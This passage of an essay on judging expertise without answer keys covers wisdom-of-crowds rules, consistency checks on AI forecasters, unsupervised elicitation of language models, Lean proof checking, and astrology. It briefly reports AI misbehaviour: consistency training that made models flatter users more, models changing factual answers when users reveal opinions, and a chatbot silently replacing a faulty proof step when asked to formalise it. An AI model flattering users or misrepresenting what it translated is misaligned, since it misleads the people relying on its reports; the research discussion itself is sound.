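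Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In one study, professionals and laypeople estimated the market price of 90 artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because everyone knew that expensive works are rare. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to put a work in the higher range. These tests concern price, which anyone can look up, but the researchers also recommend the rule for panels judging artistic merit.

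This method is the most likely of these to catch a widespread error, which it can do when a minority knows better and the majority underestimates how many people disagree. It cannot catch a mistake that everybody makes, and Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can fail when the available evidence is misleading.

The surprisingly popular rule can also pick out the wrong minority. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 follow a prophet. They predict that 12% of the town believes in him, and the other 90 people predict 3%. The actual figure, 10%, is higher than the average prediction of 3.9%, so the rule concludes that the prophet is right. The same figures could describe 10 abolitionists in a slaveholding town, where the rule would give the correct answer, so the votes and predictions alone don't distinguish the two cases.

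The proof that the rule works assumes that everyone knows how the vote would go in each possible world, which excludes cases like the prophet's. This is a reasonable simplification for state capitals, since more people would call Philadelphia the capital if it were. But nobody knows how many people would have approved of slavery if it had been morally acceptable. The number may have been exactly the same, in which case the vote contains no information about whether slavery was acceptable.

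### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for forecasts that nobody can check, at least for a very long time. Forecasters earn points by predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to work hard at the question, the easiest way to predict the other's median may be to estimate the correct answer.

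Much of the method's credibility comes from how the organiser chooses the forecasters. A record of accurate predictions provides an outside check on them, but only for the kinds of question they have already answered. A community that decides for itself who counts as an expert could run the same contest with its own members and get close agreement whether or not its doctrine was true.

A shared error would go unnoticed here too, and the scoring can discourage the one person who sees it from reporting it. Suppose both groups put the chance of some disaster at 5%, but one forecaster has found good reason to think it is 30%. Unless she expects the other group to find the same reason, she will earn more points by answering 5%.

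## Testing AI systems by the consistency of their answers

Developers usually check an AI system against people's judgments. They write correct answers for it to match, or show people two of its answers and ask which is better. This stops working once the system's judgment is better than theirs. When people disagree with the system, its developers, like novices judging an expert, can't tell whether the system made a mistake or the people missed something.

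Anyone can see that a strong chess engine wins its games, but not even a grandmaster can say for certain whether it has rated a difficult position correctly. A forecast about 2040 is harder still to check, because there are no wins to observe. Researchers therefore use consistency checks, which test whether a set of answers obeys a rule that the correct answers must obey, whatever those answers are.

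### Contradictions in a chess engine

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave such rules a general form:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the AI system and the x's are questions. P is a relation that a person can verify between the questions, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must have if P holds. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. A reader could know this years before the tournament, but not which forecast is wrong.

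The researchers tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings of the original and the rotated or mirrored board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move was a blunder.

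Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to look for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

A beginner can therefore use consistency tests to prove that a player nobody can beat has made a mistake. But these tests can't show that an engine is good, since one that rated every position 0 would pass them all.

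Fluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language models of the time on questions without agreed answers. They gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. This inconsistency showed that something was wrong without anyone having to decide who deserved bail.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

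*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning a presidential election. Someone could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. The paper uses a more elaborate version of this guaranteed profit, which researchers can calculate without waiting for the election.

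They then compared inconsistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes they knew. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. The forecasters' inconsistency, combined across ten kinds of check, had a correlation with their Brier scores of between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure.

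The individual checks differed widely in how well they predicted accuracy. The most informative one required the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. Its correlations with accuracy were between 0.69 and 0.92. Checking that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% worked fairly well on one set of questions, but on the other the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. One reason may be that this check is easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes it, but fails the first check because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

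These results came from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same pattern in 15 newer models asked about the next day's movements in share prices. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model to 20 cents against the least. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91). However, some models may have learned the real share prices in training, which would have made them look both consistent and accurate.

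The way people ask questions also strongly affects how consistent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model separately, as different users would. When they gave the model they studied most closely all 14 questions together, its contradictions nearly disappeared. When they added an irrelevant remark, such as that the person asking felt optimistic, contradictions increased sharply. This sensitivity may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was more favourable, finding that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

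Betting against the same model's forecasts of price movements two, five and ten years away would have guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. A consistency check can therefore score forecasts that nobody can verify for a decade. It is unknown whether the score indicates accuracy that far ahead, because the evidence that consistency and accuracy are correlated comes from questions with known outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

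### Whether making a forecaster consistent makes it accurate

The forecaster that gave each party 60% will have an average Brier score of 0.26 over the two questions, whichever party wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% removes the contradiction and guarantees a slightly better score of 0.25. But giving the Democrats 90% and the Republicans 10% is just as consistent, and it scores 0.01 if the Democrats win and 0.81 if they lose. A forecaster's accuracy depends mostly on which consistent set of forecasts it chooses, and it can't make that choice using consistency alone.

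Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. Its answers became more consistent on the checks that the adjustments targeted, but the adjustments did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues got better results in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches, generated questions related to each original question, and compared several ways of reconciling the answers.

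| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in size of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | All removed |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | 4.0% worse | All removed |
| Use a model trained partly on real outcomes | 9.3% better | 82–90% smaller |

The most accurate method left some contradictions in place. Besides consistency, it had two advantages: its training included the outcomes of earlier cases, and it used the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

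Training a forecaster for accuracy can make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a forecaster on outcomes reduced its contradictions, although that was not the aim. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of accuracy for someone choosing between existing forecasters. It becomes much less useful once developers train a system to be consistent, because the system can then become more consistent without learning more about the world.

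### Training a model on its own labels

Developers have a strong reason to try anyway, since contradictions are among the few mistakes they can find without knowing the answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many familiar faults of language models are failures of consistency. For example, a model may change its answer to a factual question when the user reveals an opinion, a fault developers can detect only by comparing the two answers. Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy a consistency rule with answers too vague to contradict one another, so they recommend combining such rules with ordinary training. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training caused models to flatter users more.

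The best-known method of this kind is Internal Coherence Maximization, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It starts with a model that has learned only to predict text and a collection of claims that nobody has marked true or false. The model labels the claims itself and then trains on its own labels. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

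score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the labels fit together. For each claim, the model assigns a probability to that claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when all the labels seem to follow one idea, such as mathematical correctness. The number α sets the weight of this total relative to contradictions.

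Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method subtracts a point for each contradiction. It counts a contradiction when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true, or when response A is labelled better than B and B is labelled better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, given here in slightly simpler words:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
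2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must logically have opposite labels, as must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four possible labelings. In one, honesty and cheating both count as good, and in another, lying and correct code do. These two are hard to predict because no single idea explains them. The third labels claims 2 and 4 "true" and claims 1 and 3 "false", and the fourth is the reverse. Both are free of contradictions and follow one idea throughout. The method chooses the third over the fourth only because the model, having learned from human writing, gives it a higher probability.

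A realistic collection has far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
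4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, which helps it escape a bad start. When the researchers started one test with every label wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### What the model's own labels achieved

The table shows how accurate models became after training on these labels, compared with training on labels from elsewhere.

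| Task | Method's labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct answers. They repeated the experiment with the answers deleted from the file, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with separate code.

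In the blog task, each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, and the researchers hired five people to say which was which. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while the method's labels were 80% accurate. Both sets would have passed a consistency check. The method did better because the model had learned more than the people about how men and women write. The researchers could measure the difference only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

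The researchers also designed a task that they expected the method to fail. They decided that a poem mentioning the sun was always better than one that didn't, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the preference was arbitrary and unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem. The method can draw out an idea that a model already has, but it can't discover what a particular person wants if their standard is unusual.

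Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The researchers suspect that human labels are best in maths and code, where answers are clear-cut. Another AI model gave the scores, so the chat and safety results don't show which assistant was better.

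Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral judgments. On one set of everyday claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, the method's labels matched those of human participants at least 81% of the time in all four models tested, more often than the chatbot versions of the same models did. The method did much worse on questions about which of two events was more pleasant, reaching only 60% with two of the models.

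This is good evidence that models absorb ordinary moral opinion from text, but not that they have good moral judgment, because the scores measure only agreement with people. Another of the collections also left out ambiguous cases, keeping only those on which labellers largely agreed, although most people who want a moral expert have an ambiguous case.

### When the labels follow the wrong idea

Ordinary test questions may make such methods look safer than they are, because truth is often the most obvious difference between the answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy, though they did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself. They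 also tested methods that search inside the model for a pattern separating true claims from false ones.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope that it will do well on hard ones. This is like trusting a friend's advice on a hard question because she has been right about easy ones. In their test, the easy questions were about which of two numbers was larger.

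One test used statements by politicians and other public figures that fact-checkers had already rated. The researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, they added a line to maths problems with a professor's opinion of the answer. The professor was right only half the time, and adding the line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

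Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The methods should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but they were about equally confident about both. Models trained with labels that marked the opinions as undecided did better, so the information needed to tell the two apart was available.

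The methods also did poorly at identifying dangerous computer commands when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. Easy-to-hard training was the exception, because its easy questions don't depend on the share of safe examples, but it worked well only with the larger of two models.

These tests are limited because the models were from 2024, they had to answer without reasoning first, and mixing school maths with political opinions is artificial. Stronger models may separate truth from politics more clearly, but a developer would need to know the correct answers to check whether they do.

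Canavan and colleagues noticed the political labels only because fact-checkers had rated the statements. Without those ratings, the developer would have seen consistent, high-confidence labels, just as if the labels had been based on truth. The researchers worry that a bad method used for tasks such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice might show no sign of trouble until it failed catastrophically.

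They tried two remedies. The first combines many separate patterns found inside the model, hoping that at least one tracks the truth. On the fact-checked statements, some of these combinations were the only methods that followed accuracy more than political leaning. The second adds easy questions with known answers to a method that otherwise uses none, to rule out some of the wrong ideas. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. Known answers to easy questions are an outside check, but only on ideas that would get those questions wrong. A model can compare numbers perfectly and still sort political claims by party, so questions about which number is larger can't rule out that it does.

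## Mathematics, where proof replaces observation

Mathematicians also work without an answer key, yet they have built up a large body of results that almost nobody disputes.

Nobody could establish by observation that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since anyone counting them would have to stop somewhere. Euclid proved it by showing that every finite list of primes is incomplete. Multiplying the primes on the list together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them. That number's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list.

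A popular version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes wrongly claims that multiplying the first several primes and adding one always gives a prime. For the first six primes, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Anyone who believed this can check the arithmetic and will drop the claim, whoever pointed out the error. Proofs settle disputes because they break a claim into steps small enough for trained people to accept or reject one at a time, and a critic has to say which step fails.

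A novice can follow Euclid, but it may take years of training to judge a single step in a research paper. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. An untrained reader would see only pages of symbols and could not tell whether any of the proofs was right.

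Engineers and scientists indirectly check some branches of mathematics by using them, but they check only the parts they use. Weather forecasters, for example, rely on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. Mathematicians long wondered whether solutions to these equations can break down. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out in a social media post that an answer would not radically change how people model the weather, because fluid simulation already works well. A layperson can therefore learn little from good forecasts about which mathematicians were right about breakdown.

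### When human checking is slow or incomplete

In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the proof contained an error, which Wiles repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. The final version was about 129 pages long and took months to verify.

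Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, was harder to check because he left out many details. He posted fewer than 70 pages in 2002 and 2003. Several groups then worked to fill in what was missing, and one pair wrote a book of more than 500 pages, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026).

Twelve referees spent years checking Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not verify all the computer calculations it used. Hales then led a project that checked the entire proof by computer, finishing in 2014.

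### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Sometimes the people checking a proof can't agree on whether it is correct. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. If r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once, then r is usually larger than c. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture says that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

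In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory of his own that few other people had learned. In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12, has a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating things he keeps distinct as identical. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

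The critics named the step they thought failed, as mathematicians expect critics to do. This didn't settle the dispute, because each side thinks the other has misunderstood that step. Even a professional mathematician from another field is nearly a novice here. Counting supporters and doubters doesn't help much either, because many of the proof's defenders learned the theory from Mochizuki or people close to him, while many doubters probably rely on Scholze and Stix.

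In 2026, fourteen years after the papers appeared, the proof still lacks general acceptance. Mochizuki wrote favourably in 2025 about using Lean, a program that checks proofs, to resolve the dispute.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The process has four steps:

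1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using definitions that rest on a few axioms.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. It doesn't matter how they found it.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.
4. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step passes.

If a proof relied on 30,031 being prime, for example, the kernel would reject it. Someone who knows no number theory can run this check and needs to trust only the kernel and the translation of the theorem's statement into Lean.

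Both can go wrong. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that discoveries of bugs in the kernel and similar programs spiked briefly in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

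Mistakes in the statement are harder to guard against. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement could pass Lean's check. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because a proof could pass and look like a great achievement.

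A successful check also doesn't show that a written version of the proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0, although the correct value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

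Something similar could happen with Mochizuki's papers. An AI system translating them might replace Corollary 3.12 with a different argument that works. This would prove the abc conjecture without showing who was right about the corollary. If the translation failed, his defenders could say the translators misunderstood the theory.

### What reviewers added to three AI proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the code and a four-page note.

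The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two programs confirmed that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts had carefully vetted that statement, so a proof of an easier statement could not pass.

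On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which aimed to prove a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models told Vakil of problems in it within about eight hours.

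The computer check showed that Alpöge's proof is correct but did little to explain it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them, and put Alpöge's last. The rules of the million-dollar prize for the problem also allow time for understanding. A proof must be published, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain wide acceptance, according to the Chinese news report *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026).

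Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so a single exception was enough to refute it. Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers make the stronger claim that there are infinitely many.

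The papers also reach the main result by two routes, and Lean has checked only one. The other uses methods that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted but joked that without a Lean proof of this route, "maybe it is nonsense", and invited people to help write one. Reviewers can separate what the computer has established from what still depends on readers. Without that distinction, a novice might assume that one successful check covers all six papers.

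Outside experts had more to do on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five of them, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's computer-checked proof that a pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid. The reviewers' harder task was to decide whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced.

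The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and accepted the result. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Lean could not have found either problem, because the weaker theorem was valid and its kernel has no record of where ideas came from.

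The Riemann proof needed much less expert review because mathematicians had agreed on a formal statement before the proof appeared. An outsider could run the Yang–Mills code too, but would need the committee, or similar experts, to explain what the result meant.

### What the computer leaves to experts

Some statements are so long that checking them is a large job. One example is the theorem that classifies all finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement in Lean requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that a proof of the theorem succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against many random mistakes, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false, but weaker evidence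 against mistakes that made the theorem easier to prove.

A reader may also mistake what a piece of code is for. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had any didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

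Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody seriously doubted is valuable only for what people can do with it. They describe AI-generated code for a theorem about packing spheres, which the team already working on the theorem found more trouble to tidy than to write again from scratch. Good definitions make later proofs shorter and reveal links between subjects, and people learn which definitions are good by using them.

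Torres (2026) reports in *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called AI companies' focus on benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the subject's goals. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a summit of 32 mathematicians, is milder. It recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries.

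### How far mathematicians agree

Mathematicians agree less than their reputation suggests, even about whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised.

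These mathematicians may have differed over how much a proof can leave out, since nobody doubted the calculus result. Lean largely removes that source of disagreement by requiring every step. The study still gives novices reason for caution, because two competent mathematicians can judge the same proof differently.

Evidence on whether mathematicians agree about beauty is mixed. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found that mathematicians who rated the same proof disagreed widely about its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Rentuya Sa and colleagues had people compare pieces of mathematics in pairs. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates largely agreed about which were more beautiful. The results may conflict less than they seem, because groups can produce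 similar rankings even when their members often disagree, as the food tasters did. If students and professionals have similar tastes, a sense of beauty is a poor way to tell them apart.

### What ethics would need

Mathematicians became skilled and corrected one another's mistakes long before proof assistants existed, so a lack of real-world outcomes to check judgments against doesn't rule out experts in ethics. But mathematicians largely agree on what a proof may assume and what counts as a step, which is why a machine can check their proofs.

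Moral philosophers could use Lean to check the logic of their arguments. Suppose one of them entered two premises: that a man with dementia has a right to the truth about his wife's death, and that nothing outweighs this right. Lean could confirm that these premises imply his daughter must tell him. But this would not help her, because she wanted to know whether anything outweighs that right.

Mathematicians can also disagree about starting points, but they can identify exactly which ones they dispute. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the three standard axioms on which the proof depends. Someone who rejects one of them can still accept that the theorem follows from all three. Opponents in a moral dispute could also state their premises and agree on what follows from them, and might discover contradictions in their own views. But a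 person who is sure that eating meat is permissible will usually reject any premise that implies otherwise, so the disagreement would shift to the premises without being resolved.

Ethics would also need definitions that opponents accept. The Yang–Mills committee could compare a formal statement with a theory that physicists had shared for decades. But people who disagree about whether a policy is fair often disagree about what fairness is, so a formal definition would adopt one side's answer.

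A check like Lean's is more realistic where people agree on the premises. If a hospital had precise written rules on consent, a program could show an outsider that a decision had broken them, but not that the rules were good.

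## Expert communities that lasted without testing their results

Some groups of experts have trained pupils, written textbooks and satisfied clients for generations while being wrong. In most of these groups, members decided who counted as an expert and nobody outside tested their results. Mathematicians also train and appoint one another, but they can settle disputes with proofs. Astrologers, doctors who bled their patients, psychologists who interpreted drawings, and forensic examiners who compared hairs and bite marks had no comparable method, and their mistakes lasted for decades or centuries before anyone could demonstrate them.

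### Astrology

For about two thousand years, Western astrologers have described people's characters and lives using the natal chart, a diagram of where the sun, moon and planets stood when a person was born. *Belief in Astrology* (French, Fowler and colleagues, 1991) reports that most people who have a horoscope cast think it describes them accurately. One explanation is the Barnum effect, in which people believe a vague description that would fit almost anyone is specifically about them.

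A stricter test asks clients to pick the interpretation of their own chart from several. In *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?*, Dean and Kelly combined ten such studies, covering nearly 300 people, and found that the clients did no better than chance. A client's satisfaction is therefore almost no evidence of an astrologer's skill.

The best-known test of astrologers themselves is Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), which *Nature* published in 1985. Three astrologers with ties to a respected national organisation advised on the design and predicted that their colleagues would be right at least half the time. Participants received natal charts, each with three personality profiles from a standard questionnaire, and had to pick the profile of the chart's owner. They were no more accurate when they had rated a profile as a close fit.

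Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, points out that Carlson had planned to count first and second choices together but analysed them separately. The right profile was among the first two choices 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from guessing, a gap that luck would produce about one time in 20. Ertel thinks this makes Carlson's verdict untenable but doesn't verify astrology. He is right that the test could not exclude a slight effect, but an effect that small would be of little use to a client.

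In *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, McGrew and McFall (1990) point out that Carlson's volunteers could not reliably recognise their own profiles, so the profiles may have been hard for anyone to use. For their own study, they let the Indiana Federation of Astrologers decide what information its members needed. Six astrologers nominated by the federation then tried to match 23 people to their charts, using a life history, two photographs and the results of two psychological tests for each person.

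Greenberg and Ferretti also designed their test with astrologers' help (*Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, 2024). They asked 152 people with some experience of astrology to read long descriptions of 12 strangers and pick each stranger's chart from a set of five.

| Test | Task | Correct | Expected by guessing | Agreement between astrologers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
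| Carlson | 116 charts, three profiles for each | 34% | 33% | Not measured |
| McGrew and McFall | Match 23 people to 23 charts | 1 (median) | 1 | 1.4 charts per pair of astrologers (about 1 by guessing) |
| Greenberg and Ferretti | 12 people, five charts for each | 2.5 (average) | 2.4 | 21–28% of questions, depending on experience (20% by guessing) |

The astrologers did not realise how badly they had done. In the 2024 test, the five who called themselves world-class experts thought afterwards that they had got about ten of the 12 right, but they averaged 2.2. The 17 participants whom the researchers could confirm as professionals averaged 3.3. The researchers looked at this group only afterwards, at someone's request, so the result is less impressive than it would be if they had planned the analysis. The six professionals with the strongest credentials averaged only 2.8. The test would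 be worth repeating with new professionals.

Dean and Kelly also describe a test without astrologers, using records of 2,101 people born in London during one week of March 1958. Successive births were less than five minutes apart on average. If birth charts matter, people born minutes apart should be unusually alike. On 110 measures taken at ages 11, 16 and 23, from reading scores to sociability, they were no more alike than chance would predict.

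Astrologers' low agreement with one another is as damaging as their low accuracy. Across 25 studies with nearly 500 astrologers, Dean and Kelly report an average agreement of 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. McGrew and McFall suggest that astrologers disagree because a horoscope contains hundreds of indications, many contradictory, and each astrologer has to decide which to stress. The number of indications also helps explain why astrologers trust their methods. An astrologer who already knows something about a client can nearly always find an indication that fits, and the client is likely to agree.

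Negative results have had little effect on professional astrology. Dean and Kelly cite interviews with more than thirty leading astrologers, many of whom thought scientific studies of astrology were misguided and preferred to rely on experience. About a quarter of Americans still believe that the stars and planets can affect people's lives.

### Bloodletting

From ancient times until the twentieth century, doctors drew blood to treat fevers and inflammations. In Paris in the early 1800s, François Broussais taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ, and his followers put leeches on the skin over that organ. According to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*, France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833.

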